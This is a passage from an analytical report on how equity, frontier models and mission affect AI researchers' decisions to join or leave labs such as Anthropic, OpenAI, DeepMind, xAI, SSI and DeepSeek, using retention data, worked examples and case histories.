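Some of the damage may also be temporary. A researcher who moves mainly for stock that vests quickly can leave after a year or less, and the developer they left can try to rehire them. Knight's short stay and Tulloch's departure show that a large offer may not keep someone for long. But new models come out every few months, so losing a key person for a year can hurt the developer even if that person returns.

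Meta's offers were so large that they provide little evidence of how researchers would respond to ordinary differences in pay. If a researcher earning $2.5 million accepts $75 million a year, that shows only that the researcher valued staying at less than $72.5 million a year. In the earlier example, a one-third fall in a developer's share price left its pay about $670,000 below a rival's, less than a hundredth of that amount. Someone who left for Meta might have stayed indefinitely despite the smaller gap.

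Researchers turned down tens of millions from Meta while their own employers' shares had good prospects, so the refusals are weaker evidence than they seem that these researchers would accept a loss of $670,000. A lasting loss of revenue would damage those prospects. A researcher who stays for shares expected to triple might leave once the shares looked likely to stay flat, even if a rival offered only ordinary pay.

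### Advertising paid for Meta's offers

Meta could afford its offers because it earned enormous sums from advertising. Its recruits did not have to worry about the new lab's sales, since their stock would hold most of its value even if nobody paid for the lab's models. Meta resembled the rich parent company in the first section in this way. Its success in hiring suggests that a lab with such a parent can attract researchers before it has meaningful sales of its own.

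Meta was spending advertising money to catch up with its rivals, not giving up revenue, and a recruit could expect its models to improve and its investment to continue. Nobody asked recruits to join a lab that had decided to sell less or to stop pursuing the most capable models. Some would presumably have refused, but we can't estimate how many from the people who accepted Meta's offers.

The money also came with commercial expectations. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that investors saw advanced AI as a way to improve Meta's products, keep people using them longer and sell more ads. Shareholders who accept huge pay packages for those reasons might not accept them at a lab that didn't sell its best models.

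## Do researchers move towards the labs whose value is rising?

Meta's offers were too large to show how researchers respond to ordinary differences between employers, so records of everyday moves are more useful. If researchers follow equity value, labs whose shares are rising quickly should keep more of their staff and draw people from other labs. Two firms that track careers, SignalFire and Zeki Data, have published figures that seem to show this happening at Anthropic.

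### Two-year retention

SignalFire is a venture capital firm with a database of more than 650 million people's careers. According to its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The analysis covers 2023 and 2024 and relies on what people wrote on LinkedIn. Anthropic's figure is for people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

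If people leave at a steady rate, Anthropic's 80% retention over two years means that about 11% leave each year, compared with 12% at DeepMind, 18% at OpenAI and 20% at Meta. The gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much, since four people could account for all of it if Anthropic hired 200 in the period.

The equity view does not predict this ranking. OpenAI's stock compensation grew more than fivefold in 2024, yet OpenAI kept fewer of its recruits than DeepMind, whose parent had been publicly traded for two decades. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that DeepMind used paid non-competes lasting six to twelve months. These may explain part of the difference, both by discouraging resignations and by distorting the data. Someone who resigned after 18 months and then spent six months on garden leave might still list DeepMind as their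 employer during the leave, and so count as having stayed two years.

The figures also cover whole companies. Meta's figure includes everyone from advertising staff to AI researchers, because LinkedIn does not list the company's AI division separately. At six leading labs, recruitment, personnel, finance and legal staff make up about a sixth of employees, based on figures in SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026).

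That later report has no new retention rates for the labs. *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (Gergely, 2026) repeated the old rates in June, but they describe people who joined by early 2023 and completed two years by early 2025. Most of the rise in Anthropic's valuation came after that.

### Moves between two labs

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. The report does not give the number of people who moved or state whether it adjusted for company size.

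The relative size of two labs can greatly affect the ratio of moves between them. Suppose OpenAI has 2,000 engineers and Anthropic has 500. If 80 go from OpenAI to Anthropic and 10 go the other way, the ratio is 8 to 1. But 4% of OpenAI's engineers went to Anthropic and 2% of Anthropic's went to OpenAI, so an engineer at OpenAI was only twice as likely to switch. The number of vacancies also affects the ratio, since a lab that hires 1,000 people in a year will take more from every rival than a lab that hires 100.

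Even so, a ratio as high as 8 to 1 probably reflects some real preference for Anthropic. These engineers were moving to the lab with the lower valuation, since OpenAI was worth more throughout 2023 and 2024. This is consistent with the equity view, because a smaller company has more room to grow. But Nolan also mentions Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic in 2024 after criticising OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. SignalFire credits Anthropic's culture, the autonomy it gives researchers and the popularity of its Claude models with programmers. LinkedIn profiles show when people changed jobs but not why, so we cannot tell from this data which explanation is right.

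### Arrivals for each departure

Zeki's figures are more recent and better match the group this report covers. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that Zeki tracked 20,900 people at ten companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026. Zeki counted research scientists, research engineers and similar technical staff, but not managers, executives, interns or non-technical employees. Zeki Data (2025) describes its dataset as the most accurate of its kind, but outsiders cannot check this claim because the data are proprietary.

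Zeki divides the number of people who joined a lab by the number who left.

| Lab | Period | Arrivals per departure | Average yearly growth in these staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 | not given |
| Google DeepMind | second quarter of 2023 | about 12 | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | third quarter of 2026 | about 2 | 27% |

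DeepMind's latest ratio covers a different period from its rivals'. It also covers less than a full quarter, because Zeki compiled the data before the end of September.

A lab's growth affects the ratio as much as its ability to keep people does. Consider three labs that each start the year with 1,000 researchers:

| Lab | Departures | Arrivals | Researchers at year end | Arrivals per departure |
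| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 1,600 | 2,500 | 16 |
| Slow-growing | 100 | 150 | 1,050 | 1.5 |
| Stable | 30 | 30 | 1,000 | 1 |

The first two labs lose the same share of their researchers, but one has a ratio more than ten times the other's. The stable lab loses the smallest share and also has the lowest ratio.

If *g* is a lab's growth over the year and *q* is the share of its staff who leave, both as fractions of the staff it started with, then arrivals equal *g* + *q* and

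arrivals per departure = (*g* + *q*) / *q* = 1 + *g*/*q*

Rearranging gives *q* = *g* / (ratio − 1). With Zeki's figures, about 7% of Anthropic's researchers leave each year (1.52/21), compared with 21% of OpenAI's (0.97/4.7) and 27% of DeepMind's (0.27/1). Anthropic's ratio is eleven times DeepMind's, but DeepMind's departure rate is less than four times Anthropic's.

These estimates are rough because they combine an average growth rate over several years with a ratio from a single period. The estimate for DeepMind is the least certain. If DeepMind grew by only 10% in the past year, a ratio of 2 would mean that 10% of its researchers left, which is close to Anthropic's rate. Slower hiring could also explain the whole fall in DeepMind's ratio since 2023. If 5% of staff leave every year, the ratio is 12 when the lab grows by 55% and 2 when it grows by 5%.

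SignalFire published its own ratios in August 2025, covering engineers of all kinds over one year. According to OODA Loop, they were 2.68 at Anthropic, 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. The order matches Zeki's, but Anthropic's ratio is about an eighth of the one Zeki gives. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) defines the measure as engineers hired for each one who leaves. On that definition, if Anthropic had doubled its engineering staff in the year, it would have lost engineers equal to 60% of its starting number. That is very hard to reconcile with 80% retention over two years. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) warns that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI is difficult to assess because both companies are small and have short histories. The ranking of the labs is therefore more believable than the size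 of the gaps between them.

### Why researchers left DeepMind

DeepMind was for years the leading destination for AI researchers in Europe. Zeki found that in 2022–23 the lab made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. Some of this drop may reflect other employers hiring more. If total hiring in the region grew to 2.6 times its earlier level, DeepMind's share would have fallen this much even if it hired as many people as before.

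In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who could not imagine the lab now releasing "the transformer papers". Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and OpenAI built its business on it. A former DeepMind researcher complained that the company now cared more about products than about releasing results for the public good, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for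 the GPT Models*. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing.

Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that DeepMind began losing more people at about the same time. A plausible explanation is that the new rules removed a reason to stay. If DeepMind's researchers, like the biologists in Stern's study, had been accepting lower pay in order to publish, a rival's higher offer would have become more tempting once publishing got harder. Those who left for Anthropic or OpenAI are unlikely to have moved in order to publish more, because those labs also publish little.

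DeepMind also moved people from open-ended science to its commercial Gemini models. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." According to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, its Nobel Prize-winning system for predicting protein shapes. DeepMind had reassigned most of the original researchers over the previous year, some to Gemini and others to scientific projects such as enzyme design and nuclear fusion.

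Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people who wrote the 2021 AlphaFold2 paper have left DeepMind. Over five years, that is about 11% a year, the same rate as SignalFire's data imply for Anthropic's early recruits. Zeki also found that specialists in language models and in systems that also handle images or sound made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan describes this as a net loss, but it may not be one, because more people may have joined than left. If two people joined for each one who left, the lab lost 19 such specialists and gained 31 for every 100 departures.

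Google's losses of senior researchers were more serious. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini and a co-author of the transformer paper, left for OpenAI. Google had paid more than $2 billion to hire Shazeer and part of the team at his start-up, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic the same week, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him.

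On 5 August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced that he was leaving after 27 years to start a company with three other senior researchers. The same day DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, gave up day-to-day control of the lab. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by about 5% on the news. A researcher with $2 million in unvested Alphabet stock would have lost about $100,000 on paper, so even a very large parent company cannot fully protect a lab's staff from losses when there is bad news about the lab.

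DeepMind's models had meanwhile fallen behind. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), and three engineers blamed the company for not prioritising programming ability. Some staff were also publicly disputing the company's defence contracts, the kind of complaint the mission view would predict.

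The five current and former employees who spoke to Fortune said shares in unlisted rivals were only one of several reasons for the departures. The leavers' destinations partly support this. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40% went elsewhere, some to start-ups that former colleagues had founded. If pre-listing shares had been the main attraction, Meta, which had been listed for 14 years, would probably not have taken more people than OpenAI. Money may still have mattered a great deal, since Meta could offer large sums in cash and in stock that recruits could sell.

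### What a rich parent did for DeepMind

DeepMind has most of the advantages guaranteed in the thought experiment, and its staff also receive shares in a wealthy parent. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff during the August reshuffle that the company had the talent, compute and distribution to compete. Shazeer, Jumper and Dean left despite these advantages, but the lab was still hiring about two researchers for each one who left.

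Access to compute is also less of a reason to stay when researchers can keep it after they leave. Alphabet has invested in Dean's new company and will supply it with cloud computing, so his team could leave without giving up Google's chips. Dean said that working outside a public company would leave room for decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interests. Commercial pressure was a reason to leave for him and for the researchers who disliked the turn to Gemini.

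A developer that gave up revenue could reduce this pressure, but it would still need good models. DeepMind fell behind despite its compute, which frustrated some staff. A lab with a guaranteed supply of chips can therefore still lose its position at the frontier, which researchers may care about more.

### Departures from xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost its founding team while its equity was very valuable. Musk merged it with his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. Four of the eleven co-founders other than Musk had already gone. One of them, Kyle Kosic, had joined OpenAI. Another, Igor Babuschkin, had started a venture capital firm, and a third, Greg Yang, had left for health reasons. Within days of the merger, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left too, according to Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, and at least six other researchers also went within a few weeks.

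| Date in 2026 | Co-founders gone, out of eleven |
| --- | --- |
| Just before the merger | 4 |
| 11 February | 6 |
| 16 March | 9 |
| 28 March | 11 |

The March figures come from Fortune (2026) and The Next Web (2026). Fortune also counted about a dozen departures among senior engineers. SpaceX listed on the stock market in June. 字母榜's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026), a Chinese account, reports that more than 4,400 current and former employees became millionaires on paper, and names several xAI engineers who had stayed. The last co-founders had left less than three months before the listing, which was widely expected.

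The xAI co-founders who left may not have given up much. The company began in 2023, so if their grants vested evenly over four years, by March 2026 they could leave and keep roughly two thirds of their shares. If those shares were valuable, they may even have made leaving easier, since the co-founders had less need of the remaining third.

The Next Web blames Musk's management style, which it considers poorly suited to researchers with many other options and little tolerance for instability. There were also tensions over the pace of product development, and xAI's programming tools faced strong competition from OpenAI's and Anthropic's. But some people may not have chosen to leave, and a ratio of arrivals to departures doesn't distinguish layoffs from resignations. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reports that Musk wrote in March that xAI "was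 not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt. The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reports that SpaceX later laid off around 60 people who worked on xAI's image and video generator.

Eleven co-founders are too few to establish how much equity matters to researchers in general, but their departures show that a high and rising valuation is not always enough to keep people at a lab.

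### Causes that rise together

By mid-2026 Anthropic had fast-growing revenue and valuation, some of the best models, and a reputation for taking safety seriously, all of which might attract researchers. Gergely reports that Anthropic accounted for about 35% of coaching requests at a firm that prepares engineers for job interviews, compared with 17% for Google and 16% for OpenAI. Gergely attributes this to momentum and to a "halo effect" from Anthropic's apparently principled stance. Axios reports that the expected stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI gave them a financial advantage over companies that were already public.

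When several causes rise together, data on researchers' moves can show only their combined effect. Suppose Anthropic loses 10% of its researchers a year, an otherwise similar lab loses 16%, and the whole difference comes from Anthropic's shares, models and mission. The shares might account for all six percentage points, or each cause might account for two. The departure rates would be the same in both cases. But if Anthropic then gave up so much revenue that its shares lost all their appeal, its departure rate would rise to 16% in the first case and 12% in the second.

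To separate the causes, researchers would need cases in which one changed while the others stayed the same. The three views make different predictions about such cases:

| What changes | Equity view | Frontier view | Mission view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lab's shares fall, but its models and safety policies stay the same | More people leave | No change | No change |
| The lab's models fall behind, but its shares hold their value | No change | More people leave | No change |
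| The lab gives up sales for safety, its shares fall and its models stay competitive | More people leave | No change | Fewer people leave |

DeepMind comes closest to the second case, because Alphabet's share price depends on much more than Gemini. Gemini 3 was among the best models when Google released it in November 2025, and Gemini 3.5 Pro was badly late by the following summer. Low departures after Gemini 3's release and high departures during Gemini 3.5 Pro's delays would support the frontier view. However, the shares of Anthropic and OpenAI were also becoming more attractive in those months. Separately counting moves to companies that were already publicly listed would help, although those companies' pay and models were changing too.

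A comparison within one lab would isolate the effect of equity better. Anthropic's valuation more than tripled between February and November 2026. A researcher who received a $2 million grant in February might have held about $6 million in shares by November, while a colleague who received a $2 million grant just before the listing still held about $2 million. Both worked with the same models and under the same safety policies. If researchers with more valuable unvested grants were much less likely to resign after the same length of service, the difference would measure how much equity discouraged them from leaving. Anthropic has the records to make this comparison, but outsiders would need the date and size of each person's grant, which career profiles do not include.

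## Can a lab with little revenue attract and keep researchers?

Anthropic's revenue, share price and models all improved together, so we can't tell from its success in hiring which of them researchers cared about. Labs that earn little or nothing are more useful for separating these factors. Some have had very valuable shares and others none, and most have had rich backers who paid for their chips.

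### OpenAI as a charity

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity that was funded by donations and sold nothing. Its founders, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had to compete with Google and Facebook for researchers. Emails released in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI show how they recruited.

Brockman told Musk in February 2016 that OpenAI had first offered each member of the founding team a salary of $175,000. Altman then heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000 and asked the team to promise to ignore other offers. It also gave them shares in Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran. New recruits could take a $125,000 annual bonus in cash or in shares of Y Combinator or Musk's SpaceX. OpenAI had no equity of its own, but it could offer equity in companies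 its founders ran. A donor could do the same for a lab that gave up revenue, and the shares' value would not depend on the lab's sales.

The same email compares OpenAI's terms with rival offers. Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million a year, so he gave up most of that to join. DeepMind had offered John Schulman about $250,000, so he may have given up nothing.

As an American charity, OpenAI had to publish what it paid its best-paid staff. Its tax filing for 2016 shows that Sutskever received more than $1.9 million, and that Ian Goodfellow, who joined from Google in March, received more than $800,000. OpenAI spent about $7 million on its 52 employees that year, and more than a quarter of that went to Sutskever. He told the New York Times in 2018 that he had turned down offers several times larger. OpenAI evidently relied on its mission and research to attract people,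 but it also paid a few of them a great deal.

OpenAI's record of keeping researchers was mixed. Ian Goodfellow returned to Google after about a year, and Andrej Karpathy left for Tesla in 2017. Ilya Sutskever, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman stayed much longer, but OpenAI could give them equity from 2019, so there are only about three years of evidence on how well the charity could keep researchers without it.

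### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company under the charity's control that could give equity to investors and staff. OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, for attracting and keeping talented people, and for building supercomputers. The emails suggest that compute was the more urgent worry. In January 2018 Karpathy, by then working for Musk at Tesla, warned him that OpenAI was burning cash and could not compete with Google on its existing funding. So it is unclear whether the charity would have needed to offer equity if someone had guaranteed it enough chips.

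OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that went to its nonprofit. Staff equity was also capped. Such a cap can greatly reduce the value of shares even if it rarely applies. Suppose a share has a 1% chance of rising 1,000-fold and a 10% chance of rising 20-fold, and otherwise becomes worthless. Its expected value is 12 times its starting price. A cap of 100 times lowers that to 3 times, which removes three quarters of the expected value.

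Investors and staff accepted these terms, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. The founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek proposed a similar cap to investors in 2023, but none of them invested, according to labindex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026).

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) reports that SSI has no revenue and does not plan to sell AI products in the near future. Even so, investors valued it at $5 billion within three months of its founding. According to 余's *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (2026), its valuation was about $32 billion by July 2026.

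SSI had raised $7 billion by then and mostly used Google's chips. That month the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest a reported $5 billion more. SSI said the deal would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026).

Only 33 people listed SSI as their employer on LinkedIn, though the company is secretive and may have more staff. If 30 non-founding employees shared a tenth of the company, each would hold about $107 million on paper. The tenth is a guess, but the example shows how a lab with no sales can still offer its staff very valuable equity.

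That did not keep Gross, SSI's first chief executive, who left for Meta in June 2025. Sutskever replaced him. Gross's case is weak evidence about ordinary researchers, because he was best known as an investor and Meta also bought out his venture fund. Outsiders can't easily judge whether SSI has kept its researchers, because it publishes no papers whose author lists they could compare from year to year.

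SSI has postponed revenue but has not ruled it out. 余 reports that SSI plans to build safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without releasing products first. But *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, August 2026) reported that a first product might be near.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, co-founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with several former colleagues. Five months later it raised about $2 billion, a record for a start-up's first large funding round, and its valuation passed $10 billion. Nvidia has supplied money and compute.

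By August 2026, four co-founders of Thinking Machines had left within a year. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Lilian Weng left in July, days after the lab released its first model, Inkling. In her farewell letter, 宁 reports, Weng wrote that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life. She had considered a smaller role but decided it would not suit her. Within days she rejoined OpenAI to work on using AI to improve AI, according to *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026).

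All four chose much larger companies, where they could expect more compute and, in Weng's case, a more focused job. If their equity was on an ordinary four-year vesting schedule, they gave up more than half of their original grants in a company that investors valued highly. But three of them went to OpenAI, whose shares were also valuable and which people expected to go public soon, so those three may not have lost money overall.

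Thinking Machines had enough money, employed famous researchers and was free to set its own direction. People still left, which suggests that being a founder can itself be a reason to leave. A founder who wants to do research may have to manage people and raise money.

### Start-ups with a price but no sales

Several leading researchers who left large companies in 2026 raised money before they had anything to sell. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Nolan reports that it raised $1.1 billion in its first round, at a $5.1 billion valuation. If the valuation includes the new money, investors got about 22% of the company, and Silver and his staff kept shares worth around $4 billion.

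Lin Junyang, who ran Alibaba's Qwen models, resigned in March. Two months later he began a start-up that investors valued at $2 billion, although it had no product, no revenue and no announced name, according to 宁. Jerry Tworek, who had thought OpenAI too cautious, started Core Automation with early backing from Nvidia. Jeff Dean started Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, and Alphabet backed it.

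Investors were paying for the chance that these people would build something valuable. A headhunter quoted in *DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026) said some senior staff at large Chinese companies indirectly ask venture investors how much they could raise, then resign if the figure is high enough and otherwise keep their well-paid jobs. This is one person's account, but it is what the equity view would predict.

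The table compares these labs. DeepSeek's figures are for its first outside funding round, in June 2026.

| Lab | Money raised | Valuation | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSI | $7 billion before Nvidia's investment | about $32 billion | none |
| Thinking Machines Lab | about $2 billion in its first round | over $10 billion | not disclosed |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | none reported |
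| Lin Junyang's start-up | hundreds of millions of dollars | $2 billion | none at its first round |
| DeepSeek | about $7 billion | about $59 billion | forecast of about $0.7 billion a year |

A developer that gives up revenue could also lose researchers to start-ups like these. Its best-known researchers could leave to found their own without an offer from a rival. Most researchers could not raise a billion dollars on their reputation, but they could join a start-up founded by someone who had.

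### DeepSeek before it had a share price

DeepSeek is the closest real example of a lab with a rich patron and little interest in sales. Liang Wenfeng launched it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. His principle was "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization", according to a Chinese account of the company translated by Sinocism (2026). In 2026 Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek was not trying to win consumers or maximise its revenue from businesses (TechNode, *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth*, 2026).

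DeepSeek did have some customers. In February 2025 it published an analysis that put a typical day's income from its R1 model at $562,027, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. That would be about $205 million a year. But DeepSeek releases its models openly, so companies that run them on their own machines pay it nothing.

The support from DeepSeek's patron had limits too. One estimate put the lab's compute at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H800 chips, a tiny fraction of what China's largest cloud companies had, according to 虎嗅's *DeepSeek的悖论* (2026).

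DeepSeek mostly hired new graduates and former interns. Of the 172 researchers who worked on its first three generations of models, more than 70% were under 30 and more than 70% had no doctorate, labindex reports. Unusually, most researchers went home by seven in the evening, and they had no fixed deadlines or formal performance reviews. 宁 reports that their assigned work took about half the day and they could spend the rest exploring their own ideas. Some may also have accepted lower pay for the chance to build a reputation.

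Rivals did hire some of them away:

| Researcher | New employer | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luo Fuli | Xiaomi | November 2025 |
| Wang Bingxuan | Tencent | late 2025 |
| Ruan Chong | DeepRoute.ai, a self-driving car company | January 2026 |
| Guo Daya | ByteDance | April 2026 |

Guo was a main author of the R1 paper. 宁 reports a rumour that ByteDance's package was worth nearly 100 million yuan, or about $15 million. The technical report for DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, marked 10 of its nearly 300 authors as having left. That is only about 3%, but the ten were core researchers, and the count omits anyone who left too early to work on V4. labindex found that most people stayed and that no whole team had left.

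Money and research direction both contributed to the departures. 虎嗅 notes that some of those who left worked on video generation or on models that handle images and sound, and Liang had decided not to pursue video. A developer that gave up a line of business could likewise lose the researchers who specialised in it, even if it could still pay them well.

### How DeepSeek put a price on its shares

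DeepSeek's staff had options, but no outside investor had ever priced the company. This mattered more after two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu, went public and their shares rose. According to labindex, DeepSeek's employees began to question what their options were worth, and Liang started working on a valuation.

In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan, or $59 billion. Liang provided about 20 billion yuan himself (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). According to 虎嗅, the Financial Times reported that one main purpose was to give employees' options a clearer value and stop rivals from hiring staff away. The terms fit that explanation, because Liang got outside money and a share price while giving up almost no control. Apart from a state fund, the outside investors got no votes and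 agreed not to sell for five years. DeepSeek also needed money for chips, so retention was probably not its only reason.

According to accounts of an investor meeting, Liang said that the first few dozen employees had never thought about the company going public and would not have joined if they had. But he also called the team's stability "more important than money and resources", in ChainCatcher's approximate wording. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript that circulated online. Fortune (2026) reports that Liang paused a second funding round in July, partly out of frustration at the leak.

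The round later resumed. Griessel (2026), in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, puts the round at $15 billion, and 冯 reports a valuation of more than 500 billion yuan. DeepSeek had only a few hundred employees. If 500 of them shared a tenth of the company, their stakes would average 100 million yuan, about as much as ByteDance's rumoured package for Guo. The actual size of the option pool is not public, but senior staff reportedly received a lot.

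冯 found that news of departures had almost stopped since the first round. The equity view predicts this, but other things changed at the same time. DeepSeek released V4 in April, and by June it was trying to at least double the size of every department. Liang also made clear to investors that he did not want them to poach his staff. Tencent, which had hired Wang, invested 10 billion yuan, which gave it a reason not to hire more people from DeepSeek. A count of news reports can also miss departures of less famous people.

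DeepSeek's investors paid more than twice as much per dollar of revenue as investors in OpenAI or Anthropic, even though DeepSeek cared less about sales. Presumably they expected its sales to grow faster. In June, 虎嗅's *起跑线还没过呢，香槟就开了* (2026) compared DeepSeek's valuation of about $50 billion with a forecast of $0.7 billion in annual recurring revenue (income from continuing customers, expressed as a yearly rate). That is about $71 for each dollar of revenue, against about $34 at OpenAI and $30 at Anthropic by the article's figures. By November DeepSeek had a product department and was reportedly planning to list in Shanghai, perhaps in 2027.

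OpenAI and DeepSeek both started with wealthy backers and a research mission, and both created equity with a recognised value after about three years. Neither was guaranteed as much compute as it wanted, so we cannot know whether they would have created the equity just to keep their staff.

### Researchers who work for government

A public body cannot offer equity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, has advertised research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. The top of that range is about a sixteenth of the average cost per employee at OpenAI's UK arm in 2025.

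The institute has still hired senior people from the leading labs. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and led safety research at DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. They gained influence over government policy and the chance to study models from several companies, which no single developer could offer.

These moves are good evidence that some people will accept a very large pay cut for a mission. The cut is easier to accept for someone who already owns vested shares from an earlier job, and some junior staff may see the institute as a way into a better-paid lab later. The institute also does not train frontier models, so it can manage without many of the specialists a developer needs. A developer that paid government salaries could probably build a good team to test models, but it would have far more trouble hiring enough people who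 know how to manage the largest training runs.

### Revenue not yet earned and revenue given up

SSI and Ineffable Intelligence can offer valuable shares without sales because investors expect sales, or a sale of the whole company, later on. A lab that has permanently given up revenue cannot rely on that expectation. In simplified form, an investor might value a lab without sales like this:

value today = chance of success × value if successful ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

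Here *r* is the yearly return the investor wants and *t* is the number of years until success. If a lab has a 5% chance of becoming worth $200 billion in five years and investors want 20% a year, it is worth about $4 billion today. The table shows how different decisions would change this value and what they would mean for a researcher who owns 0.1% of the lab.

| Decision | Value of the lab | Researcher's stake |
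| --- | --- | --- |
| Sell products in five years | $4.0 billion | $4.0 million |
| Wait eight years | $2.3 billion | $2.3 million |
| Sell in five years, but give up half the eventual value | $2.0 billion | $2.0 million |
| Never sell anything | close to zero | close to zero |

A three-year delay reduces the value of the researcher's stake by about 42%. That is a serious loss, but the remaining value may be enough to compete with other offers. If the lab gives up sales entirely, its shares are worth only what someone might pay for its technology, chips or team.

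Investors would also consider whether the lab would keep its promise never to sell, since OpenAI and DeepSeek both became more commercial than their founders first intended. If investors thought there was a 30% chance that the lab would break the promise and sell in five years, as originally planned, they would still value it at about $1.2 billion. The more they trusted the promise, the less the shares would be worth. Mission-minded researchers, however, would have little reason to accept lower pay if they didn't believe the promise. A lab would therefore struggle to attract some researchers with its shares and others with a permanent promise to give up revenue.

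Staff at an established developer would also be in a different position from recruits at a start-up. People who join SSI know that it sells nothing. Staff at Anthropic or OpenAI joined companies with fast-growing sales, and they hold shares priced on the assumption that the growth will continue. Those shares would lose most of their value at once if the company gave up all its revenue. If it gave up a fifth, staff would still own shares in a very large business, and could probably sell them more easily than a stake in a start-up with no product.

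## Do tender offers and share listings keep researchers or free them to leave?

Shares in a private AI lab have no open market, so staff usually depend on the company to arrange a sale. OpenAI and Anthropic have both arranged such sales. A sale makes working for a private lab more attractive, but it can also give researchers enough money to leave.

### How a tender offer works

In December 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI shares from current and former staff. The terms, which Fortune (2024) reported, illustrate the usual steps:

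1. The company and the buyer agree on a price, usually close to that of the latest funding round. This one valued OpenAI at $157 billion.
2. The company decides who may sell. OpenAI admitted people whose restricted stock units it had issued more than two years earlier.
3. It sets a limit per person, in this case $10 million of vested stock.
4. Staff choose how much to offer before a deadline, which was 24 December.
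5. If they offer more than the buyer wants, the company decides whose shares to include. OpenAI put current employees ahead of former ones.

Suppose a buyer wants $1 billion of shares, current employees offer $800 million and former employees offer $400 million. If current employees have priority, they sell everything they offered, and former employees sell half. That priority gives people a reason to stay even after their shares have vested, because anyone who resigns may not be able to sell as much next time.

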